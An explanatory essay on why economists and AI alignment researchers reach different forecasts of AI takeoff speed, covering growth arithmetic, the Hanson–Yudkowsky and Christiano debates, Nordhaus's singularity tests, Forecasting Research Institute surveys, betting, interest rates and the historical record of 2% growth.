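# Why economists and alignment researchers reach different conclusions about AI takeoff speed

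## What takeoff speed means and who disagrees about it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being roughly as useful as a human worker to being far beyond any human. It is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers care about it because a fast takeoff would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. Many of them expect AI to automate AI research and then improve very fast, within years. Many economists, by contrast, expect AI to raise economic growth by a few percentage points at most over the coming decades.

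The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was for US gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of what a country produces in a year) to grow about 2.5% a year. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on alignment at OpenAI, has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Writers on the subject usually define "explosive growth" as growth of at least 30% a year, which is about ten times the pace of the past century.

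### Capability and output

People discussing takeoff speed often confuse how fast AI systems' abilities improve with how fast GDP grows. An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second.

Computers are the obvious example. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. US private business productivity grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and its growth rate trended slightly downward. Seven decades of rapid progress in computing did not visibly accelerate the economy as a whole. The economist Robin Hanson observed in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that computing power per dollar doubles every couple of years, but someone using a word processor notices only a small improvement.

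In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI to follow the same pattern on a larger scale. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet their baseline for growth in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5%, and they consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely.

In his article, Hanson argues that the economy could also grow enormously faster than today's without machines quickly getting smarter. He imagines machines that are about as able as people and cheap to copy. Growth would speed up because making another machine worker takes far less time than raising and educating a person. The machines would only have to be good enough to do most mental work.

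*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that even when output does follow capability, it may follow late and all at once. As a made-up example, suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of an economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows 2%. Total growth is 2.1% in the first year, still only about 5% in the sixth, and 31% in the tenth. AI progressed at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching GDP would have seen little sign of it for most of the decade.

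For this reason some people prefer to measure takeoff without GDP. The classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board) to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, finds both terms imprecise. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. Once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the world makes in each calendar year. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed, uses the share of human jobs that AI can do, weighted by economic value, and predicts that going from 20% to all of them will take about three years.

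### Growth arithmetic

Most people have poor intuitions about compound growth. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into a yearly rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%.

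| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 13 times | about 180 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times | about 1.1 billion times |

The bottom row is included because someone has defended it, at least for a while. Moll and Imas cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as 100% annual growth.

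The table assumes that growth jumps to its new rate immediately. Moll and Imas point out that if growth rises gradually, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling within 15 years requires about 6.1% in each of the remaining ten.

Faster growth can also be temporary. If AI makes an economy 20% richer over a decade and then adds nothing more, growth runs about 1.8 percentage points higher for those ten years and then falls back. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a lasting rise in the growth rate. An economist and an alignment researcher can expect the same growth over the next few years but disagree about whether it will last.

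### Some terms from growth economics

**Total factor productivity** (TFP) is the part of output growth that more capital and more labor don't explain. A bakery that sells 3% more bread this year, with the same ovens and the same bakers working the same hours, has raised its TFP by 3%. Better technology shows up in growth statistics mostly as higher TFP. Nordhaus's 1.3% a year is a measure of this kind.

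The **task elasticity** describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which the ratio in which two tasks are used changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. If AI makes diagnosis nearly free at a hospital, patients still need someone to lift, wash and operate on them, and extra diagnoses can't replace a nurse. The elasticity here is below 1, so every task is essential. As diagnosis gets cheaper, a growing share of the hospital's budget goes to nursing, which limits how many patients it can treat. Economists call such a task a weak link. If the elasticity were above 1, the hospital could keep shifting towards whatever had become cheap, and no other task would limit it for long.

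An **idea production function** is an equation linking research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas. If ten chemists discover ten useful compounds a year, twenty chemists may discover fewer than twenty, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Discoveries may also get easier over time, because the chemists learn from each compound, or harder, because they found the easy ones first. Much of the dispute over takeoff is about how these effects would play out with AI systems in place of the chemists. Fully automated AI research speeds up on its own only if software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

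**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. A factory owner who replaces a steam engine with an electric motor gets most of the gain later, after rearranging the building.

### From Good to Christiano

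The alignment tradition starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make."

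The argument contains no growth rate and doesn't mention GDP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, later insisted on the difference between Good's thesis and claims about economic growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he observed that several people had written formulas for sharp speedups in economic growth, while hardly anyone had dealt formally with Good's thesis. He treats the return on cognitive reinvestment as the key quantity, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. A newer and narrower version of the idea is the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

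Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, describe the main subject as the likelihood of a hard takeoff, or "FOOM", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought such a leap likely. Hanson expected something closer to the farming and industrial revolutions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, retells this as a process in which many people improve many technologies and each one becomes a starting point for others.

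They were also measuring different things. In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (2008), Hanson took Yudkowsky's theory to imply that the big accelerations of the past should coincide with changes in the process of improvement itself, such as the invention of writing or of science. Hanson thought farming and industry didn't fit, noting that few early farmers could write and that writing did little for their crops. Yudkowsky answered that the theory concerned the speed at which a process finds better designs, "not production or growth rates." A wolf that burns 10% more energy to hunt 20% better is a better-designed wolf, but where prey is limited, the spread of such wolves can shrink the wolf population, so a count of wolves would miss the improvement. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky's abstractions didn't connect to the historical record, they had better connect to some other data.

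Both had a point. Output is a poor measure of how good a design process has become, as the history of computing shows. But in 2008 the theory had no agreed measurement, which made it hard to test before the event it predicted.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. He expects a "slow takeoff", in which output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling arrives with no completed four-year doubling before it. Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a powerful AGI. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world radically by then, so the acceleration will show up in the statistics.

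A drawback of defining takeoff speed by GDP is that it ties a claim about AI to a claim about the economy. As the invented economy above shows, steady progress in AI can still look abrupt when measured by output. Yudkowsky has since said he expects ordinary growth of about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe, in which case economic data would give no warning.

The word "slow" can also mislead economists. The four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff means average growth of 18.9% a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists were asked to suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 was still only 3.5%, less than a fifth of Christiano's rate. Bostrom's categories, as AI Impacts sets them out, define a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries,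 a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily count as moderate under those definitions.

In what alignment researchers call a slow takeoff, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk from AI expect no takeoff at all, and think automated research will either speed things up modestly or just keep growth at its usual 2% when it would otherwise have slowed.

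### Nordhaus, Aghion and the economists' approach

William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, asked when fast progress in information technology would speed up the whole economy. He came to the subject from outside and warned fellow economists that the background would read like science fiction. He concluded that the answer depends on how easily information can replace the labor, energy and materials used in production and the physical goods, such as food, that consumers want. If it can replace them easily, growth rises, perhaps extremely fast. If it can't, progress in information technology "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy."

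Nordhaus worked this out first for consumers, using an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts. When the elasticity between them is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their income on information as it gets cheaper, and overall growth falls toward the growth rate of handicrafts. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol had described this drag from slow-improving sectors as "cost disease". Nordhaus found a mild form of it in US consumption data going back to 1929. Goods with the fastest-falling prices lost a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

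On the production side, the inputs are labor, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital", which keeps improving. If the elasticity between capital and labor (which is related to the task elasticity) is above 1, information capital takes a rising share of production until the economy consists almost entirely of information capital producing more of itself, and growth has no upper limit. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labor force and information capital that improved 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

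Nordhaus looked in US data for six signs that a singularity was approaching. Four were absent: TFP and wage growth weren't accelerating, capital goods prices weren't falling faster, and the ratio of capital to output wasn't rising. The other two were present but weak. Capital's share of national income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital. At that pace, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the simulation, that is about when growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

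The tests are good at detecting an acceleration already in progress but much weaker at forecasting one. The data stop around 2014, before modern AI systems, and extending their trend in a straight line means assuming that machines will go on replacing labor about as easily as they did then. Many alignment researchers expect that to change. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted both that computers would be able to do anything a person can do and that productivity would not greatly accelerate. Nordhaus thought that if the first prediction came true, the second would probably fail. He and the alignment researchers therefore agree to a surprising degree about what would happen if machines could fully replace labor, but they disagree about how close that is.

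In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through electricity to computer chips. They model AI as automating the production of both goods and ideas. In both, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." They derive conditions under which growth stays steady even when machines do nearly everything, and the same constraint can prevent explosive growth when machines do research.

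Treating AI as more automation lets economists draw on two centuries of evidence, but all of it comes from a period in which people still did every task that machines couldn't. Aghion and colleagues also know the other tradition. They cite Good's article and take a singularity seriously enough to ask what conditions it would need.

### Who doesn't fit

Economists and people who work in AI overlap in their growth forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the survey, the median employee of an AI company also expected growth of about 2.5% a year. The double-digit predictions come from particular people, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has spoken of roughly 10–15%. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

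The economists Anton Korinek, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin have worked on models in which growth becomes explosive. They use the same kind of equations as their more cautious colleagues but explore different assumptions about what machines can replace. Ege Erdil works on AI but doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent.

Hanson is the hardest to place because he thinks growth could become extremely fast, yet he has been one of the most persistent critics of the idea that a single project could race ahead of everyone else. His 2008 article noted that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial one. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month, which is far faster than Aschenbrenner's 30% a year. (The magazine's opening had Hanson expecting such a change, but he explained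 on Overcoming Bias that his last draft had said it "may" follow.) In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, written after the two debated live, he called it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. He expects the whole economy to speed up together.

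## Forecasts, bets and market prices

Amodei and Aschenbrenner get quoted because their numbers are striking, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. The best evidence on what a wider group expects is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Besides the 69 economists, it covered 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on it. They answered separate questions about how capable AI will become and how that would affect the economy, so the results can show whether people disagree about AI's capabilities or its economic effects.

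### The same scenarios for everyone

Respondents considered three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all five-day jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The scenarios described what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

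The table gives each group's median answers. Growth is the yearly average for US GDP over 2025–2029 or 2045–2049.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
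| General public | 19% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups give similar forecasts except when asked to assume rapid AI progress and look ahead to mid-century. Even then, the AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years. No group's median forecast was close to 30% a year.

The economists' 2.5% forecast already includes some allowance for AI. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029 collected for the survey were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Official forecasters have also started to account for AI. In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity adjustment to its baseline for the first time, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

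In the rapid scenario, the economists also expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 (median forecast). Output per unit of labor grows 4% a year by then, about twice the recent rate, but fewer people are working.

Economists who expected modest growth mostly pointed to slow diffusion, limits on energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. Some noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the 20% of respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. A few of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure. The economists weren't very sure of their forecasts. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for growth around 2050 was 1% to 7%.

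These medians have several limitations. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121. Only two of the economists came from the sample's "well-known" group, which included Nobel prize winners. The 52 AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers, so they don't represent alignment researchers. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers toward them. Respondents could win prizes for well-explained reasoning, but not for accuracy.

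A second panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, included 51 computer scientists. Their median growth forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario was 5%, against 3% for that panel's economists, and a quarter of the computer scientists expected at least 9.3%. Technical people may well expect faster growth than the main sample suggests. The second panel's economists gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice what economists in the main survey gave it, but both groups' overall growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5%.

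### Splitting up the disagreement

The survey also includes a formal analysis of how much of the spread in growth forecasts comes from disagreement about AI itself and how much comes from disagreement about its effects.

Their appendix illustrates the method with two invented forecasters who roughly agree on how fast the economy would grow with or without the rapid scenario, but disagree on how likely that scenario is. Forecaster A gives it a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are somewhat unsure of their growth figures.

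1. Pool their views. Together they give the rapid scenario a 25% chance. Average growth in it is 7.6%, closer to A's figure because A puts more weight on that scenario. Average growth otherwise is 2.24%.
2. Compute the total variance, which is the average squared distance of possible growth rates from their overall mean. It covers both forecasters and both scenarios.
3. Separate the variance between scenarios from the variance within them. The gap between 7.6% and 2.24% accounts for 89% of the total here.
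4. Separate disagreement from personal uncertainty. To isolate disagreement about capability, give both forecasters the pooled growth figures and let only their odds differ. A would then expect 4.4% growth overall and B 2.8%. That difference makes up 11% of the total variance. The other 78% of the between-scenario part exists because neither forecaster knows which scenario will happen.
5. Do the same within scenarios. Disagreement about growth makes up 3.1% of the total, and each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth makes up 7.8%.

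For each real respondent, the researchers fitted one bell curve to the low, middle and high growth forecasts overall and another to those for the rapid scenario. They used the difference between the two curves to infer the person's view of the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They dropped respondents whose answers were mathematically inconsistent, which for 2030 growth removed 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts.

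| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Invented pair | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

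Most of the variance comes from each respondent's own uncertainty. For 2030, economists' disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI capability accounts for 16.1% of the total variance, while their disagreement about capability accounts for 0.3%. Pooling economists with AI experts barely changes these shares (15.5% and 0.4%). The survey concludes that people mainly disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy.

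The 0.3% share is small even though the economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7% or less and another quarter at 20% or more. The share is small because the calculation multiplies the spread of those odds by the square of the growth gap between scenarios. The published shares imply a gap of only about one percentage point for 2030. If the economists thought rapid AI would add ten points to growth, the same spread of odds would produce about twice as much variance as their disagreement about effects does now.

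The result depends heavily on a belief that most of the sample shares, that even very capable AI wouldn't change growth much by 2030. Because that belief is about economics, it indirectly supports the paper's conclusion. But the ratio of about 50 to 1 wouldn't hold in a sample that included many people who expect 30% growth. The calculation also capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating, and some of the AI experts had forecast growth well above that.

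The 16.1% isn't all about AI, either. About 10.5 points of it come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may be disagreeing about immigration or trade as much as about AI. Some of the rest may be disagreement about capability, because two people can both accept the rapid scenario and picture different systems. According to the paper, this effect is probably small. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

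### Cunningham's compendium

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Early entries include 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the resulting chart as showing that almost all economists expect less than 3 points, while AI insiders expect much more, possibly as much as 30.

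Many of the published forecasts arguably don't contradict each other, because they assume different AI capabilities. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth is based on the tasks that AI can realistically take over in the near term. Korinek has modeled growth above 18% a year in an economy where AI can do nearly any job. Anthropic's economic scenarios span a similar range. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), growth is 2.4% a year in the "modest" scenario, 5.4% in the "substantial" one and 15.4% in the "extreme" one. The extreme scenario also has 12% unemployment.

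The compendium includes the people whose views started the argument, most of whom a survey of ordinary AI company staff would miss. But its forecasts are hard to compare because each author chose the time period, the outcome and the kind of AI to consider. Cunningham therefore couldn't hold capability fixed and see whether the gap closed. The insiders in it are also only those who chose to publish a growth forecast, and some run or work for companies that benefit from high expectations.

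The survey can fill part of this gap, and its results are hard to reconcile with Cunningham's conclusion. If economists and insiders agreed about the economics, economists told to assume that AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030 should have raised their growth forecasts towards double digits. Their forecasts rose from 2.5% to 3.3% for the years just before 2030, and to 3.5% for the late 2040s, almost two decades after AI reaches that level.

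A defender of Cunningham could answer that the insiders are imagining something far beyond the rapid scenario, such as millions of copies of a system better than any human scientist. The scenario only sets a minimum, and the survey acknowledges that it may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI. Neither study gave both camps a scenario with AI that capable. For AI that is merely better than people at most tasks, though, the evidence favors the survey's view that economists have heard the premise and don't think the conclusion follows.

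### Why the arguments don't persuade

The two sides have had many chances to convince each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the odds of dozens of events, explained their reasoning and read each other's arguments. They could also earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand that group's views.

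One question was whether world output would grow more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%, Asterisk reports. By the end, the superforecasters had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts hadn't moved. A fivefold gap had become a tenfold one. (Asterisk calls all 80 experts AI experts, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as coming from various fields related to existential risk.)

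The participants may have had too many questions to engage properly with any of them, so the institute ran a follow-up, an "adversarial collaboration" of 22 people who started out far apart on AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months and had to summarize the other side's main arguments in a way the other side accepted. Their forecasts didn't converge either. The follow-up was mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about growth.

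The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes for 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so past accuracy doesn't settle which group deserves more trust.

In the Asterisk article, the economist Matt Clancy, who is skeptical of explosive growth, attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. Clancy's reasoning is that people come to the subject with beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI, and weak arguments shouldn't move those beliefs much. Clancy's example is a growth model by Jones and Tonetti, in which growth accelerates towards infinity under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. A reader who started out doubtful can choose the second set of assumptions and stay doubtful.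 Clancy had earlier admitted, in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, that some quite mainstream models imply explosive growth, while still taking the skeptic's side.

The arithmetic of belief shows why sharing arguments needn't bring people together. By Bayes' rule, the odds someone gives a claim after seeing evidence are

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both groups hear an argument for explosive growth with a ratio of 2. The first group goes to 9.5% and the second to 40%. Both have reacted sensibly and they are further apart in percentage points than before. To bring the skeptics to 25%, an argument would need a ratio of about 6.

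This doesn't quite fit what happened in the tournament. If both groups had read the same arguments in the same way, their forecasts should have moved in the same direction. The superforecasters halved their odds. An equal cut would have taken the AI experts from 25% to about 14%, but they stayed at 25%. So either the groups also disagreed about how strong the arguments were, or the superforecasters were responding to something else, such as each other's forecasts.

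Besiroglu, who argued against Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, gives two reasons against a very low starting belief. Growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, so an acceleration of this size has precedents, and several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates. The first is a fair reason not to start at 1%. The second is weaker because those countries were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and the question here is whether the leading economies can grow that fast.

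Other writers think the dispute is narrower than Clancy suggests. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes it largely to economists' belief in weak links. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces it to three specific assumptions that can already be tested with data. These accounts are partly compatible with Clancy's, since people may choose their assumption about weak links because of their starting beliefs. But the narrower accounts offer more hope of resolving the dispute, because such an assumption has consequences that can be checked, while a general sense of how the world works, formed over a lifetime, mostly doesn't.

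Ege Erdil's forecasts suggest that views can shift. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected US growth to pass 5% only around 2055–2060, because AI had been slow to improve at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical tasks, all of which Erdil thought harder to automate than mathematics or coding. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu still had timelines of 2045 or later and didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

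By November 2026, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts aren't about exactly the same events, so it is hard to say how much Erdil's view changed. Still, a 20% chance within about two years is high for someone who had recently found the idea implausible, even though Erdil still thinks such an explosion unlikely by then.

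### Betting on growth

People can make forecasts without risking money, and a survey that pays by the hour pays the same whether their answers are right or wrong. Some people have therefore bet on their forecasts. Benjamin Moll, who doubts that double-digit growth is near, has a bet on US growth through 2033.

Growth is a good subject for a bet because official statistics can settle it, but the result depends heavily on the end date. In the invented economy described earlier, growth is still only about 7% in the seventh year, three years before it passes 30%. A skeptic could win a bet that ended in year seven and be badly wrong by year ten. Someone with Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation could agree with Moll about 2033 but disagree about later years. The bet is a fairer test of the views of people like Aschenbrenner, who expect the acceleration within the decade.

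Winning a bet on explosive growth also may not be worth much. Someone who correctly predicts 30% growth collects the money when almost everyone is rich, and there is no collecting on a correct prediction of catastrophe. People who expect either outcome should therefore demand generous odds or refuse to bet, so refusing to bet is weak evidence of how confident they are.

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that others can invest in. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that they already do, and that their advice is mostly bullish. It included buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and options that pay out only if the stock market rises a lot. Worriers and enthusiasts agree that AI will transform the economy, which matters more to an investor than whether it might later kill everyone.

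This track record shows that some of them foresaw the AI boom before the market did. But it is weak evidence for explosive growth, because Nvidia's profits can multiply in an economy growing at 2% if enough companies want its chips.

### What interest rates imply

A market price combines the views of many people with money at stake. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that the most useful price for this question is the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate on long-term loans minus inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Halperin later co-wrote the survey.

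Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 15 years has little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, interest rates have to rise until saving matches borrowing. People who expect a catastrophe also have no reason to save, since they don't think they will live to spend the money. Real interest rates should therefore rise if people expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction.

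The standard equation for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, then growth of 2% means a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% means a real rate of 31%. The risk of extinction in a given year gets added on top.

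Share prices are harder to interpret, because expected explosive growth could move them either way. Faster growth should raise future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

Real rates are far below 31%. The US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5% in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, whether safe or dangerous, within 30 years. The yield was about 2.5% in late 2025.

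That conclusion holds for confident expectations, but bond yields are a poor measure of smaller chances. Using the numbers above, suppose growth either stays at 2% for 30 years or is 2% for ten years and 30% for the next twenty. If investors are certain that growth will stay at 2%, a 30-year bond yields 3%. A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the yield only to about 3.35%, because the bond's price depends on how much people value the payment in each future. After explosive growth, people would be so rich that the payment would be nearly worthless to them. A 10% chance of that future therefore lowers the bond's price by about a tenth, which adds about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield over 30 years. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to about 5.3%.

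A yield of 2.5% is therefore evidence against thinking that investors consider explosive growth likely. It can't show whether investors agree with the superforecasters' forecast of 2.5% or their earlier 5%, and it would be hard to distinguish either from the AI experts' 25%. On these invented numbers, yields would rise by about one point if investors went from ruling out explosive growth to giving it a one-in-four chance, and they have risen by one point since 2023. But government borrowing and central bank policy often move yields by that much, so nobody can read the rise as a forecast about AI.

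It's also possible that bond investors haven't thought about the question. An investor who thinks they are wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but might have to pay interest for many years before the price moves. Few funds can afford that, so a bond could stay mispriced until the evidence is obvious.

The link between growth and interest rates may also break down if the gains are very unequal. Both the equation and the argument assume that savers expect to get richer themselves. A programmer who expects AI to double the economy and eliminate programming jobs has good reason to save more. If enough workers do this, their saving holds interest rates down while output grows rapidly. The economists in the survey expect labor's share of income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, so this is plausible. Conversely, companies borrowing to build data centers push rates up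 even if the AI they run adds little to growth.

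## The record of growth and of earlier technologies

People who expect ordinary growth and people who expect explosive growth both appeal to history. They mostly agree about what happened, but they start the record at different dates.

### 150 years at 2%

In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Chad Jones puts growth in US income per person at about 2% a year for 150 years. Americans barely used electricity in 1870. Since then they have electrified the whole economy and adopted antibiotics, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones, and growth has stayed close to 2%.

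Computers are the most striking case of rapid technical progress without faster economic growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive. Over 50 years, that increase works out to about 45% a year, while income growing at 2% a year reaches only 2.7 times its starting level. Computers also got cheaper so quickly that their share of GDP fell from about 3% to 2% over the last 25 years, even though they are everywhere. A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist considers what people in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. Few would have guessed that growth would continue at 2%.

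Jones's explanation is that new ideas get harder to find, so the economy needs another big invention every so often to keep growing at the usual rate. AI may simply be the next one, and growth might slow without it. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones notes that many of the earlier inventions also automated parts of research, so helping researchers doesn't by itself make AI special.

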